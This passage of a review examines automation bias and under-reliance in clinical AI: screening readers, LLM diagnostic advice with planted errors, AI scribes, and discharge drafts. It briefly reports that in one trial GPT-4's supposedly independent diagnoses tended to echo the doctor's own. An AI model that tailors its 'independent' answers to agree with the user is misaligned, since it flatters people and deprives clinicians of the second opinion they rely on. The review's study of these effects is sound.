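The odds that a second reader would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The correction rate was 19.1% when readers knew the source of the first opinion and 13.6% when they did not. This is the opposite of what automation bias predicts, and random allocation makes it more convincing than a comparison between hospitals would be.

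The second readers had good reason to be sceptical, because the tool raised more false alarms than the radiologists and Sossavi and colleagues had given them a one-page summary of its performance and common failures. Some of its errors were also fairly easy to recognise. Readers rejected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. The higher odds may therefore partly reflect the kind of mistakes the AI made. The extra scrutiny did not make up for the false alarms. The final decision was right in 80.8% of readings that began with the AI and 85.0% of those that began with a radiologist. Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI marks on cancers.

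Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians the same advice on chest X-rays but credited it either to an AI system or to a human expert, so the mistakes were the same for both sources. Wrong advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Sánchez takes this as a sign that the problem lies in how clinicians use advice when they are uncertain. The two experiments are compatible, because clinicians may be equally open to the same advice from either source and still find a particular tool's mistakes easier to reject.

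If Sánchez is right, replacing the AI with a colleague whose opinion the reader sees first would not solve the problem. Keeping the first reader from seeing any advice is more promising. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres in London. They kept the original first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with an AI tool from Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, making the final decision when the first reader and the AI disagreed. At one centre, the pairs also reviewed cases that both the first reader and the AI had marked for recall.

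The combination of one reader, AI and arbitration was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of five percentage points set in advance. The AI had wrongly recalled 3,124 women in the cases the arbitrators saw, and they overruled it for 2,307 of them, or 74%. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer, though most of these cancers were found only later. The AI's marks had missed the tumour entirely in 36 of the 84 cases where Warren and colleagues could check its location, so the arbitrators often had good reason to be unconvinced.

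This arrangement also gives some protection when the AI misses a cancer. The first reader has not seen the AI's output, so it cannot make her less careful, and if she wants to recall the woman, the case goes to arbitration. But the first readers in this study had made their decisions years earlier, when they expected a human colleague to read the same mammogram. Readers who know that the other reader is an AI might be more or less careful, and a study of old decisions cannot measure this effect.

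### From a test set to a working service

The test sets contain far more AI mistakes than readers are likely to see in routine practice. Twelve of 40 suggestions were wrong in the BI-RADS experiment, the software missed 35% of the cancers shown to the NHS readers, and half of the brain scans contained a false alarm. These high error rates make an effect easier to detect, but the results provide little evidence about whether a tool does more harm than good.

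That depends on how much readers gain on the cancers that the tool marks. Suppose that readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the cancers it misses, as it did for the NHS readers. With s again standing for the tool's sensitivity, they break even if their sensitivity on the marked cancers rises by

32 × (1 − s) / s percentage points

The necessary gain is only about 3.6 points for a tool that finds 90% of cancers, but about 17 points for the mixture of cases in the experiment, where the tool found 65%. A tool can therefore badly mislead readers in a test and still help a service find more cancers. AI did help find more cancers in the Swedish MASAI trial, where readers first looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks.

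Readers who see wrong AI output every few minutes might also become wary of it. If so, the experiments underestimate how easily a rare error would get past someone who has used a reliable tool for a year. Clauser warned in her editorial that even experienced radiologists who are used to good performance might overlook a change after a software update. But researchers often choose difficult images, and sensitivity could fall less on ordinary ones.

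Readers also know that their answers won't affect a patient, which might make them careless. The experimenters mostly worry that readers are more careful than usual. Kim and colleagues think that their readers searched more thoroughly because the instructions told them to look for aneurysms, and Sossavi and colleagues say that a set with many cancers may make people more vigilant. Neither experiment reproduced a full day's workload, with telephone calls and a queue of unread scans.

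The samples are also small. The NHS experiment included only 14 missed cancers, so each one changes a reader's measured sensitivity by seven percentage points. The readers had little experience of working with AI, and all the mistakes came from one company's software. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and concludes that this experiment and the BI-RADS one show that wrong AI output can mislead readers, but don't realistically estimate how large the effect is.

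### Why omissions may matter more in screening

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined radiologist in a busy screening session. The AI tool marks nothing on a mammogram, so she signs it off as negative without looking closely and misses a small tumour. Further tests would probably have corrected a commission error, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark, but no further test follows an omission error like this one. In the NHS programme, the woman whose tumour was missed would next be invited three years later, and by then the tumour may have grown or caused symptoms.

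Second readers also seem to be worse at correcting omissions than false alarms. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers cleared 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed. These figures combine AI and human first readers, so they reflect how hard it is to find something unmarked, whether AI or a person missed it.

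Checking unmarked images is also unrewarding. In the London study, the Google tool marked nothing on 93% of the healthy women's mammograms, and it left unmarked about 20 of the 352 cancers that the screening readers had originally found. Warren and colleagues' figures imply that a person who rechecked every unmarked case would find one of these cancers in roughly every 2,100 women. Readers may also see little need to look. Many in the aneurysm experiment assumed that the manufacturer had designed the software to catch nearly everything, and they showed little concern about what it might miss.

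Commission errors are much more common, and their harms add up. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the cancer rate found in ordinary screening, their AI-first arrangement would recall 208 of every 1,000 women, compared with 168 if a radiologist read first. Nearly all of the additional 40 would be healthy women who would have to wait for more tests.

Taib and colleagues suggest that, because readers can dismiss false alarms, manufacturers should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible without adding prompts. These aims conflict because a more sensitive setting usually produces more prompts. According to AuntMinnie, readers in the study took 25 seconds over a mammogram with no prompts and 34 seconds over one with four or more. The suggestion also assumes that readers are good at dismissing false alarms. NHS staff with a median of 14 years' experience were good at this, but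 the trainees who read brain scans ordered more than twice as many follow-up MRIs.

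## Experiments with language models that advise and draft

A written diagnosis is harder to check than a box drawn on an X-ray. For example, an LLM might suggest that a breathless woman of 60 has pneumonia because she has a cough, a fever and crackling sounds in one lung. Her doctor can confirm all three findings in a couple of minutes and still not know whether the diagnosis is right. To find out, he has to work out the diagnosis himself, by asking what else could explain the findings and whether the model left anything out, such as a swollen calf that suggests a blood clot has travelled to her lung.

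Notes and letters are hard to check for a similar reason. Omissions are harder to spot than false statements, because a well-written paragraph shows no gap where a fact is missing. But false statements can also be hard to recognise. In an example from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated GP record stated that the doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". The doctor had increased the dose only because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show worsening. The clinician assessing the summary found this by going back to the full record.

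*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review of ambient scribes, lists other mistakes that read naturally. A scribe may record a doctor's question as a symptom the patient reported, or a relative's illness as the patient's own. The review suggests that clinicians may check a note less closely if it reads as if a clinician wrote it. This is plausible, but it is an inference rather than a measured effect. Good writing is a poor guide to accuracy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small study of GPT-3.5, an early model, in which health professionals found the model's replies to patients more readable and empathetic than doctors' replies, but no more accurate.

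### Trained doctors and planted mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors who had studied LLMs would catch the models' mistakes. The 44 participants were registered in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and could also choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model.

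The researchers assigned the doctors at random to two groups of 22. One group received the model's recommendations unaltered. The other group received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

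Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Scores for the single most likely diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1% respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases had no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those cases, they differed by about 28 points on the three cases with errors. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the journal summary service NEJM Clinician. If the flawed advice affected only those who consulted it, the difference between the two groups' ChatGPT users was about 40 points. Both figures are rough, since the doctors who chose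 to consult the model may have differed from the rest.

The two outcomes are also linked. Under the plan in an April 2025 entry, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the best leading diagnosis would earn two points. In the record of the completed trial, it earns 18, compared with one for each plausible alternative. The "reasoning" score therefore depends heavily on whether the doctor named the right disease, so it would be surprising if one outcome had fallen without the other.

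The setting was artificial. As in the mammogram experiments, errors were far more common than in routine use, with half of one group's recommendations wrong. The vignettes also supplied the relevant facts, which a doctor in a clinic has to gather while the patient is talking. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation of live advice, notes that most randomised studies have used such static text. It too reported a sign of over-reliance.

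The Pakistani trial can't show whether AI training works, because all 44 doctors had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial does show that a 20-hour course doesn't make doctors immune to AI errors, which matters to hospitals that plan to rely on a much shorter one. The same group's later trial of nudges, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only AI-trained doctors, so it can't show the value of training either.

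*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* is more encouraging about courses. GPs and specialists in internal medicine took tests before and after a tailored AI course, and using AI after the course was associated with higher scores on clinical scenarios. But the doctors who completed both tests were volunteers and probably keener on AI than most. More importantly, a higher overall score could come entirely from making better use of correct AI answers. The study didn't measure how often trained and untrained staff accept wrong ones, which a hospital worried about automation bias needs to know.

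### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the effect automation bias. They argue that any wrong information misleads doctors, so the lower scores may have nothing to do with trust in a machine.

The trial cannot refute them, because no participants received the same mistakes from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group that worked without advice, so the size of the harm is uncertain. If the doctors would have scored 80% unaided, the flawed advice lowered scores by about seven points and good advice raised them by about five. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed advice did no harm on average, and the whole difference between the groups came from help that the second group did not get.

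Other experiments make that second possibility less likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its level without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which systematically biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, also below their unaided level. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Correct advice does not reliably produce large gains. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from access to GPT-4. These results suggest that the planted errors did real damage, though how much remains unknown.

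The evidence favours those who doubt that wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a machine. In Gaube and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice did about as much harm when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI system. That advice concerned images, and a long, confident explanation from an LLM might have a different effect. But anyone who claims that doctors defer more to LLMs than to human experts would need to show it by presenting the same wrong paragraph under each attribution.

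A doctor's existing knowledge may matter more than who gives the advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that medical students deferred more to wrong AI advice than experienced primary care physicians did on the same diagnostic task. Xu, explaining the findings, said that experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. Experience gave only partial protection, and the order in which people received the information also mattered.

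An explanation can still help someone who can judge it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of GPT-4 advice for radiologists, with the model's own mistakes left in. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation and those who saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications. Step-by-step reasoning gives the reader particular claims to disagree with, which a bare answer does not. Accuracy was averaged over right and wrong advice, so the format that helps most overall might still make some wrong answers more convincing.

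The trial in Pakistan fits the broad definition of automation bias used here, because the doctors had a case description and reference sources that could have revealed the errors, and some followed the LLM's advice anyway. It does not show that they would have resisted the same advice from a consultant. This matters when a hospital chooses a remedy, because teaching doctors how LLMs fail should help if they trust machines too much, but will do less if any confident suggestion can mislead them. In that case, it would make more sense to have them write down their own diagnosis before they see the advice.

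Doctors do not necessarily adopt an LLM's assessment when they have a real patient in front of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in clinics, tested a chatbot called PreA that assessed patients for the doctor. The researchers compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classification program could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have concluded anyway. Finding out what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong would require a separate analysis of those cases.

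### Abbreviations in children's discharge documents

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a paediatric emergency department that examined mistakes an LLM made in real documents. Researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 with AI drafts and 59 without. Clinicians reviewed each draft before signing it and edited 48 of the 58.

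| Errors in the AI drafts | Found in drafts | Removed by clinicians | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions with no support in the record | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 22 | 6 | 16 |

The clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported additions but only 27% of the wrong expansions. An invented symptom or instruction probably stands out to someone who has just treated the child. A wrong expansion replaces something the clinician did write. If a doctor types "BS normal" after listening to a child's chest, a model might turn "breath sounds" into "bowel sounds". Doctors check both and often find them normal, so the sentence looks ordinary. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to remember what she meant or check her original note.

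No discrepancy in the 117 final records was rated seriously consequential, but the trial was too small to rule out serious errors. Even if none of 58 documents contains one, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The error counts were also small, and the trial took place in a single department and did not follow the children's health after they went home. The trial's main measure was how well families understood the documents, and they understood the AI-drafted ones about as well as the conventional ones.

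The missed expansions reflect the kind of error more than the general quality of the staff, since the same clinicians were fairly good at one form of checking and poor at another. A hospital could have the software leave abbreviations as the doctor typed them, or show the original beside each expansion, instead of asking everybody to be more careful.

### Notes and messages with fewer inventions and more gaps

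AI summaries have improved, but more in avoiding invented information than in avoiding omissions. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reported on 100 emergency visits summarised by GPT-4, now an old model. Hallucinations, meaning invented information, appeared in 42% of the summaries, and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Most of the errors had little potential for harm. According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, a 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later Google model, found hallucinations in only two of 100 clinical summaries but omissions in 25. The two studies used different records and methods, so the figures don't measure progress precisely. If the pattern is general, though, the remaining errors are increasingly omissions, which a reader cannot see in the draft.

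Ambient scribes still make mistakes that anyone would notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, published in October 2026, recounts how a scribe in a cardiology clinic turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for plant care. In another draft, the scribe added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient described a history of cancer treatment. The second mistake is more dangerous because it would make sense in another doctor's letter, so a GP who received it would have no reason to doubt that the cardiologist had given the advice.

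It is hard to measure how many of these errors remain after the doctor's review, because many evaluations rely on the same doctors to find them. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* also used clinicians' audits of their own notes, and the scribe was considered safe as long as somebody examined every note before submitting it. Such audits can show what kinds of mistakes a scribe makes, but a doctor who overlooked an omission while reviewing a note will often overlook it again while filling in a survey about it.

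*Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Lukac and colleagues in which two AI scribes brought some improvement in measures of burnout but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Doctors who feel less exhausted may be better able to check the notes, or they may be so relieved not to write them that they check less carefully.

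In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians reviewed 100 AI-drafted replies to patients and found errors in 57, mostly in clinical reasoning. Two LLMs used as automated checkers flagged only 43 and 36 of the messages. They also flagged communication and readability problems more often than the physicians did, so a hospital that relied on them would get more warnings about style and fewer about clinical errors. The physicians had been asked to look for errors, so their results may not show how many they would catch while clearing an inbox between appointments.

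Correcting AI drafts properly may take up the time they are meant to save. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own.

Documents that clinicians write without AI also contain errors. In the comparison of GP summaries mentioned above, assessors found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In a South Korean study reported by the urgent-care journal JUCM, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases without AI and later edited AI drafts for the same cases. Assessors scored the edited drafts 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the physicians' own notes 4.20. A service can therefore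 have better notes with AI even if its doctors miss many of the AI's mistakes.

### Why edits are a poor measure of oversight

Hospitals and vendors often measure how much clinicians change a draft, because software can count this automatically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that studies of AI-drafted messages commonly measure edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. The vendor of the scribe that the 31 physicians used also reported the percentage of each note that the physicians had edited.

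In the paediatric trial, clinicians edited 83% of the drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors listed in the table were still there when they signed. Frequent editing isn't proof of close supervision, because some edits only change the tone, shorten a sentence or add a greeting. Edits can also make a document worse. The Korean physicians' edited notes scored slightly lower for completeness than the untouched AI drafts (4.23 compared with 4.34), so some of their changes probably removed useful information.

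Trends in editing are just as ambiguous. The following invented figures describe a clinic that produces 100 AI drafts a month, with at most one error in each.

| Month | Drafts with an error | Errors corrected | Drafts changed only in style | Total edited | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| June, if the tool has improved | 10 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 2 |
| June, if doctors are reading less carefully | 40 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 32 |

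In both cases, the manager sees the number of edited drafts fall from 80 to 40. Even if she counts only genuine corrections, she finds eight in each. The editing data are identical, although one clinic has become much safer and the other is sending out three times as many errors as before. To tell them apart, she needs to know how many errors the drafts contained before editing.

Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find errors that persist. This comparison mainly shows what the doctors changed. A wrong abbreviation that appears in both versions looks the same as a correct one, so an auditor also needs the original notes or, for a scribe, a recording of the consultation. Somebody other than the doctor who signed the document should do the audit, on a random sample that includes drafts nobody edited. The clinic can then calculate what share of each type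 of error, such as inventions or omissions, its staff catch. This is slow, which is presumably why so many services count edits instead.

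## Experiments in which staff reject correct advice

If the doctor in the imagined heart clinic dismisses a correct "abnormal" result, her patient is no worse off than without the tool, so this harm is easy to overlook. But the clinic had the answer that could have helped him, and it may have bought the tool instead of paying for a second doctor's opinion. Researchers cannot count such patients in experiments with planted mistakes, so they also need to record what people do when the tool is right and the person is wrong.

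### How researchers measure under-reliance

Researchers usually ask staff for a first judgement, show them the tool's advice and then ask for a final judgement. A case counts as under-reliance if the first judgement was wrong, the advice was right and the person did not switch to the right answer.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) used this method with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 skin images on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI rating and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and set it to be wrong on five of the images. The table covers the cases in which either the dermatologist's first rating or the AI's rating was right, but not both.

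| First judgement | AI advice | Final judgement | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Still wrong | 1,245 |
| Wrong | Right | Corrected | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | Still right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Changed to wrong | 82 |

The dermatologists took up correct advice in only 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they needed it. They failed to use correct advice 15 times as often as incorrect advice misled them. If they had copied every AI rating, they would have been right 79% of the time, but their accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to 65%.

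The scoring makes the resistance look somewhat greater than it was. Ratings between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who raised her rating of a melanoma from 20 to 55 was counted as rejecting the advice, although in a clinic she would probably have taken a biopsy. But on average the dermatologists moved their ratings only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's, so most of the resistance was real. Those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice and more of its mistakes.

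By contrast, clinicians in other studies often accepted AI advice, including some that was wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy Across Clinician Experience*, asked 13 ear specialists and trainees in Seoul to diagnose 100 images, first unaided and then three months later with an AI tool that was right on 95 of them. Their figures imply that when a doctor's unaided diagnosis was wrong and the tool was right, the doctor switched to the correct diagnosis in 84% to 87% of cases.

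The Seoul tool was more accurate, which may explain part of the difference, but the order of events may explain more. The dermatologists had given a rating moments before they saw the advice, whereas the ear doctors saw the AI's answer before they decided. Writing down a diagnosis first should protect people from wrong advice, but it may also make them cling to their own wrong answer.

### Why one visible mistake can end trust

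Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people may avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than the alternative. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* discusses this research and adds that the aversion depends heavily on the task, and that giving people even a little control over the algorithm can reduce it.

Some loss of trust after a mistake is reasonable. Suppose a nurse thinks there is a 90% chance that a new tool is good, meaning it is wrong in 5% of cases, and a 10% chance that it is poor, meaning it is wrong in 30%. If its first answer is wrong, she should then be only 60% sure that it is good. If the same mistake follows 20 correct answers, she should still be more than 99% sure. She will overreact if she remembers the mistake but forgets the correct answers, which are easy to forget because an answer that agrees with her own doesn't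 change what she does.

The kind of mistake a tool makes also affects whether staff trust it. A nurse who sees it miss an obvious fracture may conclude that it will be useless on difficult ones. That would be a sensible inference about a colleague, but software can fail on images that people find easy and still find fractures that people miss.

Some clinicians are inclined to accept or reject AI advice before they have seen any mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its recommendations.

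### Doctors who gained little from GPT-4

The best-known example of doctors failing to benefit from a capable model is a late 2023 experiment in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure why the model's advantage disappeared, so it does not show that the doctors saw better answers and rejected them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors' prompts were part of the reason. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave the model each case in full, while nine of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had previously used it at most once. Some doctors may never have received the correct answer from the model.

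The scoring may also have favoured the model. The final diagnosis earned only two of the 19 points for each case, and most of the rest were for listing alternatives, the findings for and against them, and the next steps. A doctor with ten minutes for each case may leave out items that a program would fill in. The gap between 76% and 92% therefore does not measure how many diagnoses the doctors got wrong by ignoring GPT-4.

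Doctors do change their minds when they see the advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort and asked four questions. For the first two, the doctors answered, read a prepared response from GPT-4 and could then revise their answer. For the other two, they questioned GPT-4 themselves. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the improvement came on the first question, for which only 12% had initially chosen the correct answer of giving a full dose of aspirin and sending the patient to the emergency department.

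This experiment used a single scenario, and some answers might have improved on a second attempt with a researcher watching, even without advice. Still, it is evidence against the idea that doctors simply refuse to listen to a chatbot. In another trial from the same period, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, although Goh, Bunning and colleagues note that the GPT-4 group did no better than GPT-4 alone.

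Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial of clinician-AI collaborative workflows* (2026), tried to remove prompting as an obstacle. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse a case separately from the doctor, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy physicians worked on the same cases as in the 2023 trial. They scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered first and then revised. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's scored 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

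Among doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on these decisions, which again suggests that committing to an answer makes it harder to accept a better one.

But the AI also seemed to adjust its answers to match the doctors'. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Doctors have no reason to reject a list that repeats their own diagnoses, but they also learn nothing new from it.

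Everett and colleagues credit the design for the improvement because GPT-4 alone did about as well as it had in 2023. But their trial had no group using the ordinary chatbot, and its participants were more used to AI, with only 8% never having used it before. A trial would have to randomly assign similar doctors to the two versions to separate the effect of the design from that of experience.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found a benefit when 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 62% of consultations without the AI assistant and 75% with it, though the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. This trial and the one by Everett and colleagues both appeared in 2026 but tested old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 respectively, and dismissing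 a stronger model's advice would more often be a mistake.

### Radiologists who count the same shadow twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists, gives the most detailed account of how experts combine AI output with their own judgement. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI tool's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers treated the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer.

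The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and fell when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors: the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as if it were independent of their own reading.

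Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray. Of 100 patients whose X-rays look like this to her, 20 have pneumonia. The AI then gives a "raised risk" result, which it gives for 80% of all patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without.

If the AI has detected something she missed, its result is new evidence. The AI would give a "raised risk" result for 16 of the 20 patients with pneumonia and 16 of the 80 without. Half of the patients with that result would have pneumonia, so she should raise her estimate from 20% to 50%.

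If the AI is only reacting to the same shadow, it would give the same result for all 100 patients, and 20 of them would still have pneumonia. She should stay at 20%, because moving to 50% would count the shadow twice.

The radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were always new, but gave it too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own view 0.88, on a logarithmic scale where the correct weight for each is 1. With these weights, the radiologist in the example ends up at about 30% in both situations, which is too low if the AI has found something new and too high if it has not. Telling her to trust the AI more would bring her close to 50% in both, which corrects the first error but worsens the second. To avoid both errors, she needs to know what the AI is reacting to.

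Radiologists who only underweighted the AI's estimates would still have done better with the AI than without it, but counting evidence twice can make them do worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. That would avoid badly combined opinions, but nobody would check the cases assigned to the AI. The experiment used an academic tool from 2019 and did not show the radiologists whether its estimates were right, which they might learn over months of use.

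### When rejection is justified

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* defines under-reliance as rejecting useful advice "without adequate reason". The last condition matters because staff sometimes have good reasons.

The tool may work badly in their hospital, in which case nurses who learn to expect little from it are right. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in use that had an area under the curve of 0.63 when researchers tested it independently. This means the model rates a patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who does not 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

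Staff may also have information that the tool lacks. A shadow on a chest X-ray may be pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more likely. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested received only the image, and giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Sometimes the tool misinterprets the information it has. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one doctor corrected the AI after it reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C).

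Frequent false alarms should lower trust, but they don't always justify ignoring an alert. In the earlier screening example, where one flag in 12 is right, a nurse is right to think any given alert is probably false. But if each check takes five minutes, she finds one sick patient for every hour of checking, which is well worthwhile for a condition that can kill within a day. If each check takes an hour, the service may need a better tool or a higher threshold for alerts.

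### Telling sound from unsound rejection

A hospital needs to know whether staff reject wrong advice more often than correct advice, and a high overall rejection rate is not enough to judge this. When the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study disagreed with the AI, they did not adopt its answer in 90% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 86% of cases where it was wrong, so they resisted correct and wrong advice at similar rates. The ear doctors rejected about one in seven correct recommendations but at least two-thirds of the wrong ones.

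Even selective rejection can do more harm than good if the tool is very accurate, so the hospital should also check who was right when staff overruled it. Yi and colleagues reported how often the ear doctors were right. The last column of the table is calculated from the tool's five errors. It gives a range because the doctor and the tool may both have been wrong in some cases.

| Doctors | Recommendations rejected | Doctor right | Tool right |
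|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 | 11 | 13–15 |
| Senior trainees | 30 | 14 | 10–16 |
| Junior trainees | 48 | 8 | 32–40 |

Professors rejected the largest share of the advice they disagreed with, 34% compared with 20% for junior trainees, but they were right almost as often as the tool. The junior trainees would have done much better to accept its answers. Choosing staff for training by rejection rate alone would therefore have picked the wrong people. The numbers are small, and the researchers had excluded images on which two experts disagreed, where a doctor's doubts may be most useful. Some diagnoses also changed for reasons unrelated to the AI because of the three-month gap.

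These comparisons are harder in a working hospital because a dismissed warning often leads to no further test. If a doctor overrules a cancer alert and sends the patient home, the record shows no cancer, which makes her decision look right. The hospital would need to follow up a random sample of dismissed warnings, or ask a specialist who does not know the doctor's decision to review them.

Reviewers should also ask why a doctor rejected an alert, because she may have believed the warning but disliked the proposed remedy. *Multiple suggested care alternatives and decision making* (Altinger, 2025) reports a trial of 402 primary care physicians, who were more likely to change a treatment plan if an alert offered at least two suitable alternatives instead of one. Some doctors who dismiss an alert with a single suggestion might therefore have accepted a different one, and more trust in the software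 would not have helped them find it.

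## Before-and-after studies of unassisted skill

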